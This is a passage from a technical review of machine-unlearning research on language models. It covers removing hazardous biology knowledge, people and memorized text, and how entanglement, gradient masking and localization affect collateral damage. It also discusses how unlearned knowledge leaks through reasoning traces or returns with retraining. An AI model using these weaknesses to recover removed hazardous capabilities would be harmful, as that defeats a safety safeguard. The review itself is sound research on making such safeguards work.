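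If the angle is 90 degrees and the rotation goes halfway, the activations keep about 71% of their component in the supposedly protected directions and lose 29%. A full rotation would remove that component entirely. The subtraction prevents the system from pushing directly along those directions, but the reasoning component still shrinks whenever the gate allows steering.

### Removing a person from an ordinary model

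Ordinary models can also lose a topic without losing much general reasoning. In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) removed knowledge of 30 real people, one at a time, from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their method prompts the model for facts about the person, written as short triplets such as "Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort", and trains it not to produce them. It repeats the prompt throughout training to catch facts the model still produces. It also trains the model not to produce longer descriptions that the original model wrote.

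After unlearning, neither model could name the person from a description or fill in facts about them, even though the original model had answered every test item correctly. Mistral's average on seven benchmarks of language, commonsense and scientific reasoning fell from 62.2% to 59.1% with gradient ascent and to 59.9% with NPO. When the researchers instead ran plain gradient ascent on Wikipedia text about the person, the average fell to 45.0%, so the choice of training text made a large difference even with the same basic algorithm.

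The removal did more damage to facts about other people. With the new method and gradient ascent, Mistral could still name 70% of the other people it had known and complete 84% of the facts about them. With plain gradient ascent, these figures were 9% and 12%. Asking for facts by type, such as birthplace or occupation, made the removal more precise and raised the reasoning average to 60.6%. The three-point drop without this refinement may be larger than it looks, because the average combines tests on which guessing earns different scores.

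The clearest case came from Yamashita and colleagues, who taught Mistral the biographies of invented people. They then used NPO to remove everything they tested for about the target, and the reasoning average was 62.9%, compared with 62.6% before. This separation is easy to demonstrate, though, because nobody would expect commonsense reasoning to depend on a fictional author's birthplace.

### Why one clean removal outweighs many collapses

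If a model's mathematical reasoning depended on its knowledge of hazardous biology, every method that removed the knowledge would damage the reasoning, however carefully researchers designed it. A collapse in mathematical performance after unlearning is consistent with this hypothesis, but equally consistent with the method having broken something else. A single model that has lost the biology and kept its mathematical reasoning contradicts the hypothesis, even if a dozen cruder methods damage that reasoning.

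Wang and colleagues' two versions of R²MU show that a collapse after unlearning can make separable abilities look inseparable. The version without the mathematics loss scored 32% on WMDP and 0% on MATH-500, while the full version scored 31% and 84%. Likewise, NPO's zeros would have been weak evidence of inseparability even if no better method had existed.

Even a clean removal shows only that the reasoning can work without the knowledge. The two might still have shared parts of the network before unlearning, and the retain loss might have preserved the shared parts that mathematics uses. The argument also requires that the knowledge is really gone and that the benchmarks test the reasoning that might have depended on it, and both conditions are doubtful here.

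RMU fails the first condition in some cases, because the model writes the correct answer in its trace and then gives a different one. R²MU eliminates nearly all of these leaks by scrambling activations, but the facts may still be in later layers. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether further training would bring the knowledge back. REDaCT and R-MUSE don't change the weights, so they can't have removed any knowledge from them.

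The choice of benchmarks is a problem too. AIME and MATH-500 contain no virology, so they probably don't require knowledge of it. R²MU also trains models to preserve their activations on mathematics solutions, which makes mathematical reasoning the kind most likely to survive. GPQA is a somewhat better test because most of its questions are outside mathematics, and the R²MU models scored within two points of the originals on it. But gains in other subjects could offset a loss in biology, and Wang and colleagues don't break the total score down by subject.

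None of these benchmarks tests reasoning about the removed subject, where reasoning seems most likely to depend on knowledge. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) introduces a benchmark for multi-step reasoning about forgotten facts, but a model can fail such questions because it lacks the facts. To distinguish missing facts from impaired reasoning, researchers could put the facts in the prompt and ask the model to draw a conclusion from them. A model that had lost only its knowledge of virology should be able to reason from a page of virology as well as it reasons from a page about an unfamiliar board game. A model trained with R²MU would probably fail this test, because the method teaches it to produce scrambled activations on any text that resembles the forget papers, including a prompt that supplies the missing facts.

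## Removing memorized text while keeping reasoning

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to delete the parts of the weights that a model uses to recite memorized text on any topic, instead of targeting one subject such as virology. They then compared the model's answers with and without the facts in the prompt.

The edited model recited far less memorized text and recalled fewer facts, but it could still answer questions about a passage in its prompt and solve logic puzzles. It also became much worse at arithmetic, which one might have expected to be preserved along with logic.

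### Why memorized text looks flat on average

The method relies on curvature, which describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. For a small step of size $\delta$ in a direction $v$, the rise is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^2\, v^\top H v$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. (The slope itself is close to zero after training.) A direction is flat if the model can move along it without its predictions getting much worse.

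For a single memorized passage, some directions are very steep, because slightly changing certain weights makes the model lose the exact wording. But each passage has its own steep directions. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 texts, one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text and zero for the rest. Its average curvature is 0.1, a tenth of the average for a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text. Directions that look flat on average should therefore include those that store individual passages, while the steep ones should be those that matter for many texts.

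Calculating $H$ for a whole language model is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and recorded the activations entering each weight matrix $W$ and the gradients at its output. From these they extracted typical input patterns $v_j$ and output patterns $u_i$, and rewrote the matrix as a sum of components:

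$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$$

Each component turns one input pattern into one output pattern. Its estimated curvature is $\lambda_i\mu_j$, where $\mu_j$ measures how strongly the input pattern occurs in the sample and $\lambda_i$ measures how sensitive the loss is to the output pattern. The researchers kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. This must have removed at least 40% of the components, and probably many more, since a few components can account for most of the curvature.

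The edit changes two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, a 32-layer model with public training data. It requires no forget set, although the researchers used known memorized passages to choose the layers and the amount to delete.

### How much the model stopped reciting

Merullo and colleagues collected training passages that the model had memorized, gave it the first 64 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. The edit lowered the rate of exact recall from 99.9% to 3.4%. On historical quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. In a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, the rate fell to 2.8% on the training passages and 27.7% on the quotations.

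The comparison method was BalancedSubnet (BSN), which learns from a forget set which individual weights to switch off. On the larger model, BSN did nearly as well as the curvature edit on the training passages (6.0%) but left 60.0% of the quotations intact. Perplexity on other text rose from 19.0 to 22.8 with the curvature edit and to 23.6 with BSN.

The edit missed some famous texts. The edited model could still recite the opening of the US Constitution, though when given "Double, double toil and trouble", it repeated the phrase instead of continuing to the next line. Changing the position of the prompts also doubled the average length of the correct recitation, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Zeroing a component deletes it, but the model may also store the same text elsewhere. Merullo and colleagues don't claim full removal and think memorized text would probably resurface with further training.

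### Facts, arithmetic and logic

The table shows OLMo-2 7B's accuracy on selected tests, with above-chance losses in parentheses. Closed-book tests require the model to recall a fact, while open-book tests supply it.

| Test | Original | Curvature edit | BSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 78.0 | 64.8 (17%) | 76.6 (2%) |
| PopQA, closed-book | 80.7 | 59.8 (26%) | 77.9 (3%) |
| TriviaQA, open-book | 76.0 | 72.0 (5%) | 70.8 (7%) |
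| OpenBookQA with the relevant fact | 88.8 | 89.4 (none) | 88.4 (1%) |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 67.5 | 44.7 (34%) | 61.0 (10%) |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 (60%) | 27.2 (7%) |
| Object counting | 62.4 | 39.6 (37%) | 45.6 (27%) |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 (none) | 75.6 (3%) |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 (none) | 56.8 (none) |

TriviaQA gives the best evidence that recalling a fact and using a supplied one are separable. The open-book version adds a relevant Wikipedia page to the trivia question. After the edit, the model lost three times as large a share of its score without the page as with it. The original model scored about the same on both versions, so a difference in difficulty can't easily explain the gap.

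The lost facts were mostly rare. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points, while accuracy on one of the rarest, company chief executives, fell by 78% of its original value. This fits the curvature account, because few texts would use the weights that store a rare fact. It also fits Shallice's resource artefact, in which general damage impairs rare words first.

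The evidence on logic is weaker than the evidence on facts. In several of the reasoning tests, the original model scored barely above chance, so its score had little room to fall. When tracking three shuffled objects, for example, it scored 34.8%, and guessing would score 33%. On Boolean expressions, the edited model answered only 12 more questions correctly out of 250. Merullo and colleagues print one example of this improvement, in which the edited model groups the expression wrongly and evaluates part of it wrongly, but the two mistakes happen to produce the right answer. I think logic survived the edit, but these results don't convince me that it improved.

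The evidence for an effect on arithmetic is much stronger. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, the mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, which erased more than half of the model's margin over random guessing. Computer science started at a similar level and didn't fall (26.1% before and 26.3% after). In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same working as the original, down to the final sum of 20, 80 and 160, but then gave 220 instead of 260. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Merullo and colleagues work, attributes most of the loss on mathematics benchmarks to errors like this one.

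Merullo and colleagues also checked whether the tasks harmed by the edit were the ones that used the deleted components. In the three edited layers, they measured how strongly each task's activations matched the steepest 10% of input patterns and the flattest 50%, relative to memorized and ordinary text. Memorized text activated the flat patterns about 1.6 times as strongly as OpenBookQA did. Arithmetic and closed-book TriviaQA both leaned toward the flat patterns compared with ordinary text.

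This matches the order of the losses, but the published comparison covers only four tasks and shows only a correlation. A stronger test would be to delete an equally large set of components that the model hardly uses for arithmetic, and see whether it can still do arithmetic.

### Is arithmetic stored like facts?

The model may have memorized arithmetic answers the way it memorized facts. Alternatively, arithmetic may be fragile because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, in which case any edit of this size would damage it.

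Merullo and colleagues did not test a random edit, so the closest thing to a control is BSN. It harmed arithmetic far less than the curvature edit did, even though it raised perplexity slightly more. This shows that an edit can raise perplexity this much without making arithmetic collapse. But BSN also changed the model's ranking of likely next tokens less. On a scale where 1 means the ranking is unchanged, BSN scored 0.97 and the curvature edit scored 0.91.

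Merullo and colleagues also made an edit that would have been a better control. It kept the largest components of the matrices (their top singular vectors) without considering curvature. It scored 0.91 on the same scale, had a perplexity of 22.5 and suppressed recitation about as well. They left it out of their benchmark tables, so we don't know how it affected arithmetic.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found independent evidence that arithmetic is fragile by studying Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model seems to estimate the carry into each column as a continuous quantity and then round it down. If the true value is 0.96, a little internal noise can push the estimate past 1, making the digit one too high. When the model wrote the wrong digit, simple classifiers could often still read the correct one from its activations. Deleting components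 could well add similar noise, although the sheep answer is off by 40, which is not a carrying error.

In an earlier paper, *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for weights that mattered for word problems but not for reading comprehension or MMLU. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, these made up under 2% of the weights and were spread fairly evenly through the layers. Setting them to zero removed nearly all of the model's mathematical ability, but lowered its other scores about as much as zeroing the same number of random weights. Results were similar in four other models.

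A model could lose its mathematics and keep most of its general knowledge, which counts against the idea that arithmetic and facts are stored together. The curvature edit caused a slightly different deficit, though. It could leave the working for a word problem intact but make the calculation wrong, whereas Christ and colleagues' model could no longer produce coherent working.

A third possibility is that arithmetic uses a general rule that occupies very little of the network. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which Merullo co-authored, traces how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. The addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's feed-forward neurons, and the model uses the same ones for weekdays, hours and plain sums. When the researchers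 copied the internal result of a months question into an unrelated addition problem, the model usually gave the sum from the months question.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how these neurons work in groups. Each group computes a different property of the sum, such as whether it is odd or even, its remainder after division by 5, or its last digit, rather than retrieving a memorized answer.

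Such a procedure could still have low curvature. Curvature reflects how much the model's predictions on the sampled text depend on a direction, and most text contains little addition. A rule that works for every sum but is seldom needed would therefore score low, as a memorized passage does. I find this the most plausible explanation, but it combines results from two different models, and nobody has shown that OLMo-2 adds in the same way or uses the edited layers to do it. Researchers could test it by measuring curvature on text full of arithmetic and repeating the edit. If arithmetic then survived, it would have seemed similar to memorized text only because of the choice of sample.

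The sample used to measure curvature does matter in other networks. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, followed up the curvature result using exact calculations for each layer instead of K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on data with 10% of the labels deliberately wrong, which it could learn only by memorizing. In one late layer, keeping the steepest directions separated the true labels from the memorized ones well when they measured curvature on correctly labeled images, but less well when the sample included wrong labels.

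The results also depended on the layer. In a second classifier, which had memorized 500 images of random noise, keeping about 45 directions in the first layer preserved nearly all of its accuracy on real images but under 30% on the noise. In the last layer, accuracy on real images and accuracy on noise rose and fell together. Bernstein and colleagues thus confirm that curvature can separate memorized from general structure, but they didn't test fact recall or ordinary arithmetic, so their results don't establish what happened in OLMo-2.

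### The missing reverse lesion

The curvature edit removes recall but leaves most reasoning intact. To complete a double dissociation, a second edit to the same model would have to leave it clearly worse at reasoning and clearly better at closed-book recall than the first edit did. The model's errors on reasoning tasks would also have to come from faulty reasoning, not from an inability to write normally or understand the question.

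BSN beats the curvature edit by 11.8 points on closed-book TriviaQA but trails it by 1.2 points on the open-book version. It also does much worse at sorting words alphabetically, where its score fell from 13.6% to 0.4% and the curvature edit's didn't change. But the open-book gap is small, and the BSN model sometimes answers ordinary prompts by repeating the word "measure", so its losses may have little to do with reasoning.

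Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, found that they could reduce either recall or reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B with little effect on the other. Disabling the components most active in recall lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling those most active in reasoning lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Random edits of equal size lowered both by 2%.

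This study has the right design because it includes the random control missing from Merullo and colleagues' work, but it used only 30 questions of each kind, so a 14% drop is about four questions. A model could also very easily answer some of the reasoning questions from memory, such as which continent Paris is in, given that Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe. I would treat it as a promising pilot study.

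Attention heads might be a good target for a larger attempt. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) ranked the heads in two small models by their importance for using information in the prompt and for recalling stored knowledge. The top fifths for the two tasks shared 22% of their heads in one model and 19% in the other, about what two random selections would share. An earlier experiment in *DeCoRe* (2024) switched off heads that retrieve information from the prompt. This reduced closed-book recall about as much as switching off random heads did, so those heads don't seem to be especially important for recall.

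It may not be possible to remove reasoning while keeping memorized text intact if the memory depends on the reasoning. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues trained models on four-digit addition and two-step relational puzzles with some wrong answers mixed in. When the models gave a wrong answer they had memorized, they still computed the intermediate steps of the correct solution, and the memorized answer relied on that computation. Damaging the reasoning in such a model would probably damage the memory too, although an edit could remove the memory and leave the reasoning.

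## Training models with more and less separated biology knowledge

The unlearning experiments so far started with models that were already trained. Researchers could therefore vary what knowledge they removed and how they removed it, but not how entangled it was with the model's other knowledge.

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small language models on the same articles, keeping biology more separate from other knowledge in some than in others. This came close to varying only the entanglement. They then unlearned biology in each model. When the models had forgotten the same amount of biology, those with the most separate biology lost about four times less of their other knowledge under two unlearning methods, and 1.3 times less under a third.

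This is the most direct evidence yet that entanglement is one cause of collateral damage. But the researchers had deliberately separated biology from the rest, so the result doesn't show that the two are separate in ordinary models.

### Reserving part of the network for biology

Wybitul and colleagues controlled how separated the biology knowledge was with a training method called Selective Gradient Masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) presented in *Beyond Data Filtering*. In ordinary training, every passage can change every weight. Selective Gradient Masking sets some of those changes to zero, depending on the passage's subject.

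Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. In each layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. Wikipedia's own topic classifier identified the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. The training procedure treated three groups of text differently:

| Text | Reserved units during prediction | Weights that change |
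|---|---|---|
| All biology articles | On | Only the reserved units |
| A random 10% of other text | Off | Everything except the reserved units |
| The remaining 90% of other text | On | All |

The first rule stops biology articles from changing the rest of the network. The second trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved units. After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved units to zero, which should delete the biology knowledge. They chose these units before training, whereas researchers in most lesion studies have to search for the part of a system that performs some function.

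The method is a version of gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*. In one experiment, they let learning to predict the word "California" affect only one chosen number among the activations of layers 6 to 18. After training, the words most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed those words there. The researchers call this absorption. Once part of a network specializes in a subject, the model tends to learn related material there too, even if it is unlabeled.

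### Mislabeled articles and filtered articles

Absorption is useful because labels are never perfect. Shilov and colleagues measured its effect with a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabeled, so it could change any weight. After they deleted the reserved units, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabeled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network.

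Data filtering, which leaves the labeled text out of training, has no such protection, so a filtered model learns from every Spanish story that the filter misses. Leakage under masking was also lower in larger models, although the largest model in this test was still tiny.

For the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained two filtered models for comparison. The weak filter left out biology articles, while the strict filter also left out articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The next table shows how far each model fell short of an ordinary model, measured in training compute. A shortfall of 99% means an ordinary model could reach the same performance with 1% of the compute.

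| Knowledge tested | Weak filter | Strict filter | Masking, then deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth science | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general subjects because they were trained with the same total compute on fewer topics. Shilov and colleagues instead stress that the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model at any given level of performance on other subjects.

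The middle row of the table is the most relevant to separability. The weakly filtered model never saw a biology article, yet it fell only 7% short on the neighboring subjects. The masked model fell 38% short, so deleting its reserved units must have removed more than the content of the biology articles. The likely reason is absorption, since medical articles contain a lot of biology and the model probably learned some of it in the reserved units. Deleting that material could count as thorough removal of biology or as collateral damage to medicine, depending on which subject it belongs to.

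The deleted knowledge was also slow to return. Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on a mixture that was half biology. The masked model and the strictly filtered model each took 350 steps to reach an ordinary model's performance on biology, while a model unlearned with RMU took 50.

### Six models with graded separation

Wybitul and colleagues reused this Wikipedia setup, but they used masking only to separate biology from other subjects. They then ran standard unlearning methods on the complete models, without deleting the reserved units or using any information about which units those were.

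The six models had masking in 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of their training steps. Ordinary training always came before masking. Mixing the two kinds of steps at random would have produced strong separation even at low percentages, because of absorption.

The researchers then checked whether masking had worked. They ran test passages through each model, averaged the final layer's activations over each passage and scaled the results to the same length. This gave one point per passage, and so a cloud of points for each group of subjects. They used three measures of how distinct two clouds were. One is an entanglement score from Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*:

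$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_R\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\mu_R-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_S-\mu\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the point for one passage, $R$ and $S$ are the retain and forget sets, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are their averages, and $\mu$ is the average of all the points. The numerator measures how spread out each cloud is, and the denominator measures how far the clouds' centers are from the overall center. If each cloud has a spread of 1 and its center is 1 unit from the overall center, the score is 2. If each center is 2 units away instead, the score falls to 0.5, which means less entanglement.

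The other two measures make fewer assumptions about the shape of the clouds. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the clouds' averages after a transformation that also captures differences in their shape. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto 512 random lines and calculates how far one cloud's points would have to move to match the other's.

Biology became more separated from the rest of Wikipedia as masking increased, by all three measures. The biggest change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the six models fall into two groups of three. Biology also became more separated from medicine, chemistry and earth science, though by about two-thirds as much as from the other subjects.

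Masking changed more of the model than the one boundary it was meant to change. It treated the neighboring subjects and the other non-biology subjects identically, so the distance between those two groups, which served as a control, should have stayed the same. Instead, it grew a quarter to a third as much as the distance between biology and the retained subjects. Wybitul and colleagues again suspect absorption, since medical articles contain unlabeled biology and history articles mostly don't.

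### How much each model lost

The researchers applied three unlearning methods to every model. Weighted gradient ascent is a form of gradient difference that concentrates on the tokens a model predicts most confidently. RMU scrambles activations on the forget texts, as in the 2024 experiment on hazardous knowledge. Weight divergence regularization trains only on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values, so the model tends to lose whatever that training doesn't maintain.

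Wybitul and colleagues tried four to six settings of each method, with five runs per setting. They compared the models when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5. The table shows the damage in the most separated models (those with at least 60% masking) as a share of the damage in the model without masking.

| Method | Retained subjects | Medicine, chemistry, earth science |
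|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About a quarter | About a quarter |
| RMU | About a quarter | No clear order |
| Weight divergence | About three-quarters, but errors overlap | Slightly less, but errors overlap |

The second column is the harder test, because none of the methods trained on articles about the neighboring subjects. In earlier experiments, performance on a neighboring subject such as introductory virology might have fallen only because the retain set didn't cover it. Here the retain set covered none of the neighboring subjects for any of the six models, so it can't explain why performance on them fell about four times as much in the most entangled model under weighted gradient ascent.

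The evidence from the other two methods is weaker. RMU did only about a hundredth as much damage to retained subjects as weight divergence did, so a fourfold difference has little practical importance. The model with 20% masking also broke the trend. Its biology knowledge was nearly as entangled as that of the model without masking, but under RMU it did about as well as the most separated models.

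The researchers trained only one model at each level of masking. Their five runs repeated only the unlearning, so the overlapping errors and shaded bands don't show how much two models trained with the same amount of masking would differ. The exception at 20% might be an accident of one training run, and so might some of the agreement elsewhere, though it would take an unlikely series of accidents to produce the clean split under weighted gradient ascent.

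### What else masking changed

All six models learned from the same articles and went through the same unlearning procedures, so the differences in damage must come from the models themselves. This is causal evidence about the effect of masking, but not necessarily about entanglement, because masking may also have altered other properties of the models, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge.

The most worrying of these is how good each model was at biology before deletion. Shilov and colleagues found that their masked model was already poor at it. An ordinary model could match it on biology with 15% of the compute, presumably because the biology articles could change so few of the masked model's weights. Wybitul and colleagues' fully masked model had the same architecture and masking settings, so it was probably weak at biology before deletion too.

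They allowed for different starting points by measuring each model's rise in loss from its own initial value. But a rise of 0.4 may represent most of one model's biology knowledge and a small part of another's. Weak knowledge may also be easier to remove. Zhao and colleagues found that most unlearning methods worked better on images that the model had memorized less.

As a further control, researchers could train a model without masking, but on fewer biology articles, so that it knew as little biology as the masked models. If unlearning biology then did just as little damage to its knowledge of other subjects, weak biology knowledge would explain the result better than separation.

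Masking also trained the models to work with the reserved units switched off. If unlearning mostly alters those units, the other subjects may survive because the model had already learned to handle them without those units. This is arguably part of what it means for two subjects to be separate, but it is a narrower mechanism than the distance between clouds of points suggests. To test this, researchers could reserve units for geography instead and then unlearn biology. Any remaining benefit would come from the training recipe, not from separating biology.

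The three measures also cover only the final layer. Two subjects could be far apart there and still depend on the same weights earlier in the network. The results link collateral damage either to the final-layer distance itself or to something else that increased with it.

One detail does favor entanglement. The amount of masking rose in equal steps, but separation jumped between 40 and 60%, and the damage under weighted gradient ascent divided the models at the same place. A side effect that grew smoothly with masking would not produce that division. (Weak biology knowledge could, if it also set in suddenly.)

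So entanglement probably causes some collateral damage, but the fourfold figure may include other effects of masking. It was also measured in models with 254 million parameters, as a change in loss, which doesn't directly measure how well a model answers questions about medicine or chemistry.

### Varying the images or the method instead

The idea that entanglement makes unlearning harder already had indirect support. Zhao and colleagues tested it in image classifiers by varying which images the models had to unlearn. They sorted the training images by their distance from the average image in the model's internal representation, then took sets of 3,000 from different parts of the list. For one standard image dataset, the three sets had entanglement scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612.

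Every unlearning method did worse on the more entangled sets. Methods that teach the model wrong labels for the forgotten images were affected most. Zhao and colleagues suggest that teaching a wrong label for one image also makes the model more likely to give that label to the image's close neighbors, much as errors spread between overlapping examples in Dolgova and Stich's analysis of linear regression.

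The weakness of this design is that each forget set contained different images, and images far from the average may be unusual in other ways that make them easier or harder to forget. Wybitul and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the same biology articles every time. The weakness of their study is the side effects of masking, which don't affect the image classifiers, so the two studies are more convincing together than either is alone.

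A third approach is to leave the model and the texts unchanged and make the unlearning method avoid whatever the texts share. Sondej and Yang (2025) did this in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They first showed, in a small Llama model, that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" changed the weights in a way that disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly, by their measure of how similar the two updates were. Facts about chemistry, such as the sodium in salt, scored about 10%.

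A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" in many ways. It could lose the fact about France, but it could also lose its representation of what a capital is, or of what kind of word should follow "is". An ordinary unlearning step does a bit of each, because most of the activations it works with are shared by many sentences.

CIR removes the common part before it changes any weights. For one token, the change to a weight matrix is proportional to $g\,a^\top$, where $a$ is the vector of activations entering the layer and $g$ is the gradient arriving at its output. Sondej and Yang find the directions in which the activations vary most across the forget texts. They then subtract everything that lies along the average and the leading directions $p_i$:

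$$a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(a'\cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

Here $a'$ is the activation vector with its component along the average removed. They remove 24 directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients, then compute the weight change from what is left. They assume that components this common can't be specific to the fact they want to remove.

Sondej and Yang stopped unlearning Llama-3.1-8B with CIR as soon as its loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed the competing methods a rise of 3%. After retraining on other facts, CIR's reduction in accuracy on hazardous biology questions was still 80 times that of the best competitor. The ratio is so large partly because the competitor had little lasting effect. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so the competitor's reduction was at most a little over one point, and almost any durable method would beat that by a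 large factor.

CIR provides evidence about ordinary models that the masking experiment does not, because nobody had trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep hazardous biology separate. The model's representation of a hazardous fact evidently included a specific part as well as the shared part, and changing weights through the specific part was enough to suppress or remove the fact. So the entanglement was incomplete, and much of the damage from cruder methods was avoidable. It is less certain how much neighboring knowledge survived, because loss on general Wikipedia text is an average over all subjects, and a similar average hid the fact that virology knowledge had been lost in the 2024 experiment.

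Sondej and Yang caution that CIR suits facts better than tendencies such as deceptiveness. A tendency may involve representations that are common in all kinds of text, which CIR would leave unchanged.

### Does it help to know where the knowledge is?

Masking made biology knowledge more separate, but it also concentrated that knowledge in a small, fixed part of the network, and this location may explain the results. Several teams have tested this idea by teaching a model new facts through updates to a chosen set of weights, then checking whether unlearning works better when it updates the same set.

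In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used facts about invented authors and two models, with seven and eight billion parameters. When they trained the models on the facts to be forgotten, they updated only a random 10% of the feed-forward value vectors, which many researchers think hold facts. They then unlearned the facts in two ways, once changing only the same vectors and once changing only an equally large random set elsewhere.

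Knowing the true location made no significant difference. Lee and colleagues compared four unlearning methods on both models, using two scores for each, and no p-value was below 0.3. With NPO on the Llama model, for example, the score for balancing forgetting against retention was 0.619 with the correct weights and 0.625 with the wrong ones. Five runs per comparison could have missed a small benefit, but a large one would have shown up.

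The researchers conclude that a model can unlearn the same thing through many different sets of weights. But when unlearning could change only weights that didn't hold the facts, the weights that did hold them were unchanged, so the model must have suppressed the facts by learning to cancel them out or bypass them.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, tested how well the forgetting lasts. They further trained two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, on personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own random 5% of most of the model's weights. They then measured whether unlearning methods changed the right weights. A score of 1 means the method perfectly singled out the weights that held the target details, and 0.5 means it did no better than chance.

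SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, was the most precise of the three existing methods in the smaller model, but it scored only 0.515 on email addresses. An "oracle" version of gradient difference, which could change only the correct weights, scored 0.915. SimNPO made the model forget nearly as well as the oracle did, but when the researchers trained the models further on other people's details, the oracle-unlearned models revealed the fewest forgotten email addresses.

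That fits the distinction between removal and suppression, but it isn't a clean test of location because the oracle and SimNPO differ in their objectives as well as in the weights they change. The two were equally resistant when the target was a phone number or a driver's license number, so the advantage isn't general.

A later experiment supports Lee and colleagues' result. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) recorded which weights they had used to teach a model each of 36 facts. They could locate a fact almost perfectly, scoring 0.981 on the same scale as in *LACUNA*. Yet unlearning worked better in the weights that held the fact for only 17 of the 36 facts, about what chance would give. A low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, worked better for 35 of the 36.

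Location alone therefore probably doesn't explain the fourfold difference between Wybitul and colleagues' models, at least for gradient-based methods judged on the model's output. In the localization tests, knowing where the facts were didn't make unlearning more selective. Those tests held roughly constant how much the facts overlapped with everything else in the model, which masking was meant to change.

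### Building the separation into larger models

The model trained the ordinary way, without masking, had the most collateral damage under all three methods. So ordinary training seems to leave biology more entangled with other subjects than it has to be. Training on the same articles with masking can produce a better-separated network, but it takes more compute and the model learns biology less well.

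In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to five billion parameters to keep knowledge of different subjects separate. They added a small module to each layer for every subject to be controlled. Training on text about a subject always updated that subject's module but only sometimes updated the shared weights. Deleting a module then disabled the model's abilities in that subject.

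In a test on children's stories, the researchers switched on one of four topic modules at a time. The model handled the active topic about as well as an ordinary model trained with 95% of the compute. It did much worse on topics whose modules were off, matching an ordinary model trained with 61% of the compute in one example. Because the model could keep its ability on each topic while getting worse at the others, this comes close to the double dissociation that the single removals of hazardous biology lacked. However, the researchers had built the modules themselves, so it is unsurprising that they found separate components.

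Absorption also persisted in their larger models. When only half of the training text was labeled, an 800-million-parameter model performed on the removed subjects like an ordinary model trained with 60% of the compute. A filtered model performed like one trained with 85%. Roland and colleagues still warn that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate a harmful ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

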